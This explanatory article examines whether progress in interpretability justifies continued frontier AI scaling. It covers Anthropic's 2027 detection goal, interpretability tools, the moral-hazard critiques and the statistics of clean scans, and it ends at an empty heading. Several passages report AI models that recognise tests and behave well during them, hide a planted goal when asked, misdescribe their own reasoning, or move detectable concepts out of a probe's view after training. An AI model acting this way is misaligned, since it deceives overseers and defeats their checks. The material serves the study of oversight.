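# Interpretability progress as a justification for continued frontier scaling

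## What interpretability is and how it came to be linked to scaling

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) model from its internal computations, not only its outputs. Frontier scaling means training ever more capable models, at or near the state of the art, with more computing power, more data and better methods. The companies that build the most capable models do not understand in detail how those models work. Some of them expect interpretability research to reveal dangerous flaws in time, and that expectation can serve as a reason to keep building more capable models now. Critics see a moral hazard in this, because the promise of a future safeguard makes people more willing to accept a present risk.

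Much of the dispute concerns Anthropic, which trains the Claude frontier models and also runs an interpretability programme. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also bet that a mature diagnostic scan of a model's internals, an "MRI for AI", would exist within 5 to 10 years.

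### Why a trained model is opaque

Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows, but nobody writes such instructions for a language model. Developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training algorithm, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the text well. Amodei compares this process to growing a plant, where the gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but the exact shape emerges on its own. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns this way "arrive inscrutable to us".

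The developer can nevertheless read every parameter and record every intermediate value, but does not know what those values mean. A model consists largely of artificial neurons, simple units that each produce a number for every piece of text the model processes. This number is called an activation. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and in image-recognition models some did. For example, one neuron responded to cars and drew on other neurons that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture.

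That hope mostly failed in language models. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone watching only neuron 1 could not tell "cat" from "chair". Combinations can far outnumber neurons, since a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups.

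### The main tools

A feature is a pattern of activity across neurons that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise, such as a city, a sentiment or a habit of hedging. Researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a very large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be at most about 3 per cent of the total.

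A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a step of computation. It shows what the model does with a concept once a feature indicates that the concept is present.

A probe is a simpler tool that tests for one concept chosen in advance. For example, researchers record a model's activations on many texts about cats and average them to get a direction in the space of possible activations. They then measure how closely later activations match that direction. Probes take little compute and are widely used. As Astral Codex Ten points out, though, a probe's quality is limited by the examples used to build it, and it reveals little about how the model uses the concept.

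*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's standard small example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". It could have recalled the word from a similar sentence, or worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, the researchers built a substitute model that replaced the original neurons with about 30 million features, and they mapped which features strengthened which others. Features for Dallas strengthened features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to strengthen those that promote the output "Austin".

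The map described the substitute model, so the researchers also intervened on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a parallel sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement is the most persuasive part of the study because it changed the original model's output as the two-step account predicts. The two steps were only part of the mechanism, since a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside them.

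This is a modest result on a simple question, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Anthropic reported that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The underlying maps have also proved less reliable than they first looked. Astral Codex Ten describes disappointment in 2024 and 2025, when different teams mapping the same model found different features, and a feature with a clear label often turned out to respond to text that was only loosely related to the label or had no visible connection to it.

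### Scaling, misalignment and the limits of behavioural tests

Scaling has a rough arithmetic. A common estimate of the computing power used in training, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, apply to dozens of models, is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A developer who doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text therefore needs about four times the computation. Better methods then extract more capability from the same computation. Nothing in this recipe requires the developer to understand the result any better than before, and a larger model gives interpretability researchers more to explain.

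The gap matters most because of misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or behave in ways that its developers did not intend. In a mild case, a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing the task. The cases that worry researchers most involve deception or power-seeking. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but it could do great damage in one that can act on its own for long periods.

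Developers test models' behaviour extensively, and this works reasonably well for most faults. It is less reliable for deception, because a model that pursues an unintended aim and can recognise a test may behave well during the test to further that aim. Amodei compares the method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but nobody would rely on it.

Some evidence supports this worry. A model's account of itself can be wrong even when nothing is at stake. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit, yet when asked for its method, it describes the standard one of carrying the one. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, but its internal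 features showed signs of it. The experiment shows that internal evidence can reveal what conversation misses, but because the researchers planted the goal, it does not show how often models acquire hidden goals unaided.

Models' recognition of tests is better documented. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was doing suspiciously well in tests that tempted it to cheat. The company built a probe for the concept of being tested and detected the concept between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. That figure depends on the quality of the probe, and a model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone. Still, good behaviour in the runs where the concept was detected is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

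Internal evidence can also become unreliable when developers train on it. If a developer uses a probe to find a pattern associated with dishonesty and trains the model to avoid that pattern, training may remove the dishonesty, or it may move the same concept to where the probe no longer detects it. Amodei therefore argues that interpretability should serve as a hidden test, separate from training, and that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on its findings. Its value as a safeguard depends on that restraint as well as on the quality of the tools.

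### From a science to a safeguard

Interpretability began as scientific research, not as a condition for building AI systems. According to Amodei, the researcher Chris Olah was among the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding everything inside a neural network, first at Google and then at OpenAI. The founders of Anthropic made that programme central to the new company and applied it to language models. For some years the results were mainly scientific, and Amodei concedes that even a complete catalogue of concepts and circuits would not by itself reduce any risk.

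Amodei proposes using interpretability to diagnose problems in models. A developer would scan a finished model for tendencies to deceive, for power-seeking and for weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards, then treat the problem and scan again, much as a doctor uses imaging before and after prescribing a drug. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. This gives interpretability research a deadline, because a scan is of limited use if it arrives after the models it was meant to check. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", and in April 2025 he thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

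In the essay, Amodei calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work, and he asks for more research, disclosure rules, and export controls that might provide more time. He does not argue that progress in interpretability makes scaling safe. But he starts from the view that people can steer the technology's advance but can't stop it. On that view, a developer that takes understanding seriously has a reason to stay at the frontier, and each advance in interpretability strengthens that reason. A reader who doubts that view will see the same advances as reassurance about a course the company would have followed anyway.

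### Moral hazard, risk compensation and safety-washing

Critics who suspect the second reading use several terms that are easy to confuse, and the differences affect what they would have to prove.

Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else bears part of the cost. The term comes from nineteenth-century insurance. Moral hazard depends on who pays and does not require dishonesty. *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* (Lin, 2013) gives the example of a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves the door unlocked when he steps into the back office. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) describes an owner who skips an expensive fire-protection system because the building is insured, but has no intention of burning it down. Lin notes that workplace injuries do not necessarily rise with workers' compensation cover. Researchers attribute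 this to premiums that rise for employers with poor safety records, so that those employers still pay for their own carelessness.

The part about cost fits AI well. A developer collects the revenue from a more capable model, while most of the harm from a catastrophic failure would fall on people outside the company, who never agreed to a policy and receive no premium. The fit is imperfect, since the developer's own staff would suffer too. Interpretability is also a poor match for insurance, because a scan is supposed to prevent losses rather than compensate people for them.

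That feature brings the charge closer to risk compensation, which is acting less carefully because a safeguard exists or is expected. The classic case is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt. No insurer is involved, and the driver may bear all the consequences of a crash. The safeguard can still help, since drivers may give back only part of the safety they gained. Researchers dispute how common the effect is. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, while *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study, reports the opposite conclusion in its title. The AI case differs because a mature scan of a model's internals does not yet exist, so the comparison is with a driver who speeds up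 now because the manufacturer hopes to fit seat belts in a few years.

Safety-washing means describing work as reducing risk when it mainly improves a developer's reputation or products. Scholl (2022) proposed the term for AI in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Scholl acknowledges that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people involved sincerely care. Ren and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for passing off capability gains as safety gains. They scored 26 chat models on general capability and compared those scores with the models' results on benchmarks that researchers associate with safety. Results on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with capability and 79.8 per cent with training computation. A company could therefore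 raise its "alignment" score on that test simply by training a larger model.

One of these charges can be true without the others. A company may engage in safety-washing without taking any more risk than it otherwise would. A sincere research team may do excellent work that leads its employer to move faster, which is risk compensation without safety-washing. And a company that expects no help from interpretability may still face a moral hazard if the public would bear the harm from its mistakes. The same accusation has a longer history in climate policy, where Jebari and colleagues argue that treating a technical fix and direct restraint as rivals can itself encourage people to trade one for the other. Policymakers could instead pursue both, they argue, and add measures to discourage the trade. A developer could likewise invest in interpretability and accept limits on scaling.

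Even if all the charges were proved, they would not show that the argument from interpretability is wrong, because a company with mixed motives can still be right about what its research will achieve. The argument should be judged on its merits, by asking what must be true for interpretability to be a good reason for a developer to keep scaling.

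## The argument in premises, and who makes it

Amodei does not set out the case for continued scaling as a formal argument. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues for more interpretability research and largely takes it for granted that developers will go on scaling. The case for scaling comes from reading that essay alongside Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which the company explained why it trains frontier models at all. Together they yield four premises and a conclusion:

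1. Nobody can stop AI progress, although people can influence how it happens.
2. Interpretability can mature into a reliable way of finding problems in very capable models.
3. It can mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful.
4. Careful developers improve the odds of a good outcome by working at the frontier.
5. Careful developers should therefore keep training frontier models.

The first three premises come from Amodei. The fourth comes from Anthropic, which also comes very close to stating the conclusion. The company wrote in 2023 that safety research on frontier systems was necessary and required an institution that could work with large models while prioritizing safety.

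The argument also depends on two assumptions not on the list. The first is that the developer acts on what interpretability reveals, since ignoring a flaw does as much harm as missing it. The second is that the developer's presence at the frontier does not speed up the whole industry so much that the lost time outweighs the benefit of the developer's research.

### Where the premises come from

Amodei calls progress in AI "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", and says this is perhaps the most important lesson of his decade in the field. He gives his reasons later, one of them in a footnote. He considers AI so valuable that fighting the market head-on feels "like trying to stop a freight train with your toe". He also expects that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical pressure will make any slowdown essentially impossible.

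He allows exceptions. A country with a clear lead might be able to give up part of it to be more cautious. Truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible" even among competing companies, and he thinks interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. By his account, interpretability could therefore provide a reason to stop as well as the confidence to continue.

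Two years earlier, Anthropic had made the point more cautiously. It relied on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. It expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. It wrote that progress might slow or halt but would probably continue, and that although it might prefer a slower transition, it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. This forecast about the industry does not settle what any one company should do. Anthropic could stop training frontier models whatever its rivals did, and its own spending helps keep progress going.

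The premise that interpretability can mature rests on the field's recent pace. Amodei, writing in April 2025, notes that researchers could trace the steps of a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". The inference is reasonable but not strong, because fast early progress on a problem is a poor guide to how long the rest will take, and Amodei himself calls the remaining task Herculean.

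He is much less confident about timing. He bet that a mature scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035, but feared that the "country of geniuses" could arrive by 2027. He hoped that export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years to use for interpretability, but even two extra years would only extend the time to 2029. The timing premise therefore holds only if powerful AI arrives later than he feared, if interpretability matures sooner than he bet, or if something short of a full scan is enough. This makes Anthropic's less demanding goal for 2027 very important to the argument.

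The main text for the premise about careful developers is the 2023 document, in which Anthropic argued that many of the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level, so researchers would need such models to study them. Anthropic also acknowledged that research motivated by safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, and it called the choice a balancing act. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and started to release it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

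In his notes page *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the document unpersuasive. He objected that Anthropic did not address incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. It also did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. These omissions are serious because Anthropic benefits from moving faster and also judges whether it is moving too fast.

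Amodei later partly answered the question about other laboratories. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that the public could see which companies were behaving more responsibly. He also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and told them to invest in it themselves if they disliked the prospect. This could well draw more money into the research. But the commercial value of interpretability also gives developers a reason to expand. Amodei points out that businesses avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its errors, and that the law requires explainable decisions in areas such as mortgage assessment. A company that could explain its models could sell them in those markets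 and spend the revenue on training larger ones.

### Three versions of the argument

The argument has three versions, depending on which of these premises a person accepts. In the strong version, scaling is acceptable because understanding will arrive first. In the weak version, scaling will happen anyway, and interpretability only improves the odds of a good outcome. In the conditional version, scaling is acceptable only while understanding keeps up with it.

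| Premise | Strong version | Weak version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can stop AI progress | Does not require it | Requires it | Requires that the developer, at least, can stop |
| Interpretability can mature | Requires that it will | Requires only some progress | Does not require it, since failure means stopping |
| It can mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful | Requires that it will | Does not require it | Requires repeated checks instead |
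| Careful developers at the frontier improve the odds | Requires only that developers use the tools and act on the results | Requires it in full | Requires that developers stop when understanding falls behind |

The strong version of the argument replaces claims about what interpretability can do with predictions about what it will do. It therefore doesn't need the premise that nobody can stop progress. If a reliable scan were certain to be ready in time, scaling would be acceptable even if governments could halt it.

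The weak version is much easier to defend, because a tool that finds some dangerous flaws is better than no tool, provided nobody relies on it to find them all. But it supports only interpretability research. A university researcher who has never trained a large model can accept it, and Amodei himself says that many parts of the field do not need huge computing resources. To argue that a particular company should train a larger model, defenders of the weak version must also show that the company's participation does more good than harm.

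A careful company could do valuable safety research and still make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if the company stays out of the race. If it joins, its research lowers the chance by 3 points, but its competition brings powerful AI sooner and leaves everyone less time to prepare, which adds 4 points and raises the chance to 21 per cent. If its competition had added only 1 point, the chance would have fallen to 18 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and much of the disagreement about Anthropic comes from different guesses about them.

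The conditional version of the argument holds up best if interpretability research falls short, because a developer that cannot understand its models then stops making them more capable. This version requires a measure of understanding and a developer able and willing to stop. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can stop progress, because a company that tells the public a slowdown is impossible cannot also offer its willingness to slow down as a safeguard. Amodei's phrase "just barely possible" leaves a little room for both positions.

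The versions are easy to confuse because a new research result is good news on all of them. Suppose researchers learn to detect a form of deception they used to miss. On the weak version, the odds have improved a little. On the conditional version, the developer may be justified in scaling somewhat further, unless its models have advanced more than the research has. Only someone who already accepts the strong version can treat the result as a sign that scaling is safe. A developer that defends the weak version when challenged, but relies on the strong one to reassure its staff and customers, has justified less than it appears to.

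### Anthropic's position in 2023

Anthropic's early position was largely conditional. The company described three scenarios for how hard safety might be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should develop or deploy one.

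Anthropic thought interpretability seemed "our best bet" at the harder end of the intermediate scenario. It also saw interpretability as a way to tell the scenarios apart. It thought that distinguishing a safe model from one that only passes every behavioural test was nearly impossible with other approaches, but "merely very difficult with interpretability". It called the research "a big, risky bet", and hoped the work might one day allow something like a code review, in which experts either identify the unsafe parts of a model or provide strong guarantees of its safety.

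Anthropic said that "we" should always act as though a pessimistic scenario might be true unless there was sufficient evidence against it, because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it said, the right response could be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. The company also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to letting an independent organisation evaluate the models' capabilities and safety.

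These planned commitments concerned development. Amodei's 2025 warning was narrower and concerned deployment. He wrote that he was "very concerned about deploying such systems" without a better handle on interpretability. The difference matters because a developer could train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without releasing it. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, and that restricting deployment would not be enough. Amadori was responding to a later essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. On Amadori's view, even an accurate scan just before release comes too late.

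### Who holds the strong version

In 2025, Amodei held the weak version and part of the conditional one. He expressed the weak version when he wrote that the race between interpretability and model intelligence "is not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose problems and so makes powerful AI more likely to go well. His concern about deployment points towards the conditional version, as does his proposal to use part of a lead to work on interpretability before proceeding to truly powerful AI.

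He does not assert the strong version, and he worries openly that the field might not have even 5 to 10 years. But parts of the essay could support it. He bets strongly that a mature scan will exist, reports recent breakthroughs and sees "a real chance of success". A reader who remembers these passages but forgets the dates can easily conclude that understanding will come in time. Anthropic's 2023 remark about strong guarantees of safety is easy to misread in the same way, though it expressed a hope about where the research might eventually lead.

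Nanda wrote *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) to refute the claim, which he attributed to Amodei, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After rereading Amodei's essay, he found that it did not explicitly make so strong a claim, and he added an apology and a correction. He still objected to the more modest argument that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda said he had once believed both claims himself.

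Nanda's former belief is about as close to the strong version as any named researcher comes in this exchange, but it covers only part of it. Someone could believe that interpretability will eventually produce highly reliable safeguards and still think that they will arrive too late, or that developers should wait for them. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, though he was writing in a personal capacity. By 2025 he expected the research to add useful evidence to a wider set of defences but not to reach high reliability, which he tentatively defined as perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome.

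Nanda allowed for one large exception. AI systems more capable than today's, but short of superintelligence, might do enormous amounts of interpretability research and find breakthroughs that people would not. The premise about timing would then need revising, because some very powerful systems would have to come before the mature tools. Developers would be scaling to gain understanding, and would need another way to control the intermediate systems.

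The LessWrong post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* sets out a similar idea, in a description of Anthropic's strategy by Raemon, a writer on that forum. In his account, the company stays at the frontier to have a say when governments make AI policy, and races to build roughly human-level AI that can help with safety research. It uses interpretability alongside other methods to check untrusted models, and perhaps slows down briefly once the West has a secure lead over China. This is a critic's reconstruction, not a company document. The strategy he describes relies mainly on the premise about careful developers. Interpretability has only a supporting role, and the strategy does not require understanding models first.

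### Early responses to the essay

Some readers took Amodei's essay much as he presented it. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it persuasive but did not conclude that scaling was already safe. He read the essay as a call for more people to join interpretability research, and he understood its proposal for export controls as a way to let companies slow down and put more into that research.

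The sharpest disagreement was over whether interpretability could mature at all. Within weeks of Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rested on a flawed assumption. They also pointed out that Google DeepMind researchers had announced in March 2025, a month before the essay, that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, the strong version fails and the weak version loses most of its value. The conditional version would survive, but it would imply that developers should stop scaling.

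An older criticism applies whether or not the research succeeds. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued that any goal people have for interpretability can probably be achieved better without it, and that this is particularly true of countering deception. If so, the link between interpretability and scaling would be weaker, but scaling would be no more or less dangerous, since developers could turn to other safeguards. Progress in interpretability would also be the wrong measure of whether safety work was keeping up.

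Nanda accepted that a deceptive AI would probably find it harder to fake its internal processes than its answers. But he thought that people who rely on this point hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one, even though interpretability tools also produce errors. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter worried about what would happen if developers became overconfident that their methods could catch everything and made decisions on that basis. The commenter wanted serious work on the limits of the methods, with the results shown to whoever makes decisions on safety and deployment.

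Other readers objected to the opening claim that nobody can stop the technology. Amodei states it as a lesson of experience and never weighs the case for a coordinated halt. His company benefits if people believe a halt is impossible, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than his footnote about market pressure.

Yet some early readers thought the same essay endorsed a conditional pause without calling it one. They had in mind a passage in which Amodei wrote that if democracies were clearly ahead as they approached the most powerful systems, they might be able to use part of that lead to put interpretability "on a more solid footing before proceeding". This does describe a deliberate delay for safety, which a reader might not expect from someone who calls progress inexorable.

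Reading the passage as a commitment goes too far. Amodei says that a delay may be possible, depending on the size of the lead. A conditional pause usually depends on the state of the models and safeguards, so developers stop when understanding is inadequate, whether or not they are ahead. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer with poor understanding and no lead would have no time for a delay, and he expects that nobody would slow down in this situation. The danger would also be greatest then.

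A developer holding itself to the conditional version would have to say in advance what level of understanding it required and what it would stop doing if it fell short. The closest thing in the essay to such a threshold is Anthropic's goal for 2027, but Amodei does not say what the company would do if it missed that goal.

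## What would count as reliable detection by 2027

Nobody can hold a developer to a threshold without knowing what would count as reaching it. In half a sentence of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei states Anthropic's goal for 2027, which is to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." He doesn't define any of these terms, so two honest people could look at the same results and disagree about whether Anthropic had met the goal.

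### What the wording leaves open

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, which gives Anthropic either 20 or 32 months from the essay's publication in April 2025. The headline of the AiNews.com article *Anthropic CEO* uses the earlier meaning, "before 2027". The extra year matters because the field is so young. Neither deadline had passed on 4 December 2026.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases. Suppose a model has 95 faults that are ways round its safeguards and 5 that are forms of deception. A tool that finds 90 of the ways round the safeguards and none of the deception detects 90 per cent of the problems but misses the ones that worry researchers most. The essay has no list that settles what "model problems" covers. Amodei's list of targets for his long-run "brain scan" extends beyond faults to the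 model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses, and ends with "and much more".

"Reliably" might mean that the tool catches a given problem nearly every time, that its alarms are usually right, or that two teams using it on the same model reach the same answer. The last requirement is not trivial, because researchers mapping the same model have found different features.

Even the word "can" is ambiguous. A team that spends three months finding a flaw has shown that interpretability can detect it, but a company that releases a new model every two months could not use the method to check each model before release. If the team also questioned the model and searched its training data, it is unclear how much interpretability contributed.

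The 2027 goal is different from Amodei's larger bet on an "MRI for AI", which he expected between 2030 and 2035 and described as a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He uses some form of "reliable" for both but does not explain how they differ. He probably means that detection is easier than diagnosis, since a tool may show that something is wrong without showing what or why. The MRI must also work on very advanced systems, while the 2027 goal mentions only "model problems". But if such systems exist by 2027, as Amodei feared, the goal would require reliable detection in models that he did not expect a mature MRI to handle until at least 2030.

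### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic has described its interpretability work several times since then without giving a detection rate. On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic says it wants to explain models' behaviour and identify problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing. In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a similar aim, to understand how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety".

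The nearest thing to a working definition comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. One goal, now archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), concerned alignment assessments, which test a model for unwanted tendencies. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to these assessments, and it expected to try them out on models it had deliberately made misaligned. It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence in the rest, and warned that it might not finish applying the techniques to a new frontier model until after the model's release.

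A method could meet this standard without meeting the 2027 goal, or the reverse. An interpretability method that catches one in twenty of the flaws that behavioural tests miss adds meaningful signal but does not detect most problems. One that catches 80 per cent of all flaws meets the 2027 goal, but it adds no signal if behavioural tests would have caught the same flaws.

When it retired the roadmap goal in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. Anthropic was therefore using the tools routinely, but the report didn't include a measure of how often they worked. Retiring the goal left the public roadmap with no dated goal for interpretability, although Anthropic redacts parts of it.

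Anthropic set a measurable goal elsewhere on its roadmap, for finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. It aimed to build an internal method that would match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In October it reported results for 8 questions and 3 generations of its biological-weapons filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic again judged its own success, but readers could at least see what it had compared and how many times.

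Amodei's later essays are no more specific about detection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand it. He named interpretability among the things that a slower pace would help, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he also wrote that Anthropic still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. This doesn't show how close reliable detection is, because a tool might detect a dangerous tendency while leaving nearly everything else in the model unexplained.

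### What a clean scan is worth

Two measures from medical testing make the goal more precise. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a test detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. To interpret a result, a developer also needs the prior, which is the chance that a model has a serious flaw before anyone scans it. The chance that a flaw remains after a clean scan is then

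prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-positive rate)].

Suppose 10 per cent of models have a serious flaw and the scan wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. A scan with 90 per cent sensitivity misses 10 flawed models and passes 855 sound ones, so 10 of the 865 models that pass are flawed, or about 1.2 per cent. If sensitivity is only 50 per cent, the scan misses 50 flawed models, so 50 of the 905 that pass are flawed, or about 5.5 per cent. A tool that caught barely more than half of all flaws would detect "most" of them, but a model that passed would still carry more than half of the original risk of being flawed.

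The result also depends heavily on the prior. This table gives the chance of a serious flaw after a clean scan, again with 5 per cent false positives:

| Sensitivity | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Nobody knows the right prior for a frontier model, and people who disagree about it will draw different conclusions from the same clean scan. The remaining risk also accumulates across releases. If a company releases ten models after clean scans and each has an independent 1.2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 11 per cent.

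The false-positive rate mainly affects how much an alarm can be trusted, and has little effect on the meaning of a clean scan. In the example with 90 per cent sensitivity, the scan flags 135 models, 45 of them wrongly, so one alarm in three is false. If the false-positive rate were 30 per cent, three alarms in four would be false, and a company under commercial pressure would have a good excuse to ignore them. A developer that reports only a high sensitivity may have achieved it by flagging almost every model.

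### How many tests would show it

A developer has to estimate a tool's sensitivity from tests, and a few successes prove little. Suppose auditors examine four flawed models and find the flaw in every one. A tool that detects only 47 per cent of flaws would do this about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). At 95 per cent confidence, four successes out of four are therefore compatible with a tool that misses about half of all flaws.

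In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the highest miss rate *m* still compatible with the results at that confidence satisfies

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Showing that a tool catches at least 90 per cent of flaws takes 29 cases without a miss. Showing a miss rate under 1 per cent takes about 300, and a single miss raises that to more than 470. The stricter figure matters because Nanda's tentative standard for high reliability was a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. If a developer applied a similar standard to flaws and wanted to lower the estimated probability of a flaw from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it would need a tool that catches about 99 per cent of them.

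The cases must also be independent. Auditors who test 300 slight variations of one flaw in one model learn very little about other flaws.

### Unknown problems and planted flaws

All of these calculations assume that the total number of flaws is known, since the share detected is the number found divided by the total. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the total because nobody knows how many flaws were missed.

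Ecologists estimate animal populations by comparing two independent searches, and the same method could estimate how many flaws a model has. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. But this works only if the searches have different blind spots. Two interpretability teams with similar tools will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of flaw that neither team's tools can detect. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah as saying that much of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". It also reports a more hopeful view from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, who thinks that networks may be much easier to understand than people assumed. Until researchers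 know which of them is right, they cannot reliably tell whether they are detecting "most model problems".

Researchers can test detection methods on planted flaws as a substitute for naturally occurring ones. One team trains a known flaw into a model, other teams look for it, and everyone can check the answer afterwards. This is the best available way to measure sensitivity, because the experimenters control how many flaws there are and how well hidden they are. They can also compare teams that have interpretability tools with teams that don't.

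However, a result on planted flaws applies only to similar flaws, and people can plant only flaws they have thought of. Planting a flaw may also leave traces that a natural flaw would not. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a 2025 paper, notes that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A probe developed on artificially deceptive models might therefore respond to traces of the artificial training instead of the deception. A flaw that arose over a long training run might be harder or easier to find than a planted one.

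False positives are even harder to measure. If every model in the experiment has a planted flaw, the auditors know there is something to find and cannot raise a false alarm. Experimenters can include models without planted flaws, but they cannot be sure that those models are sound, so an apparent false alarm might be the discovery of a real problem.

### Why the check must stay out of training

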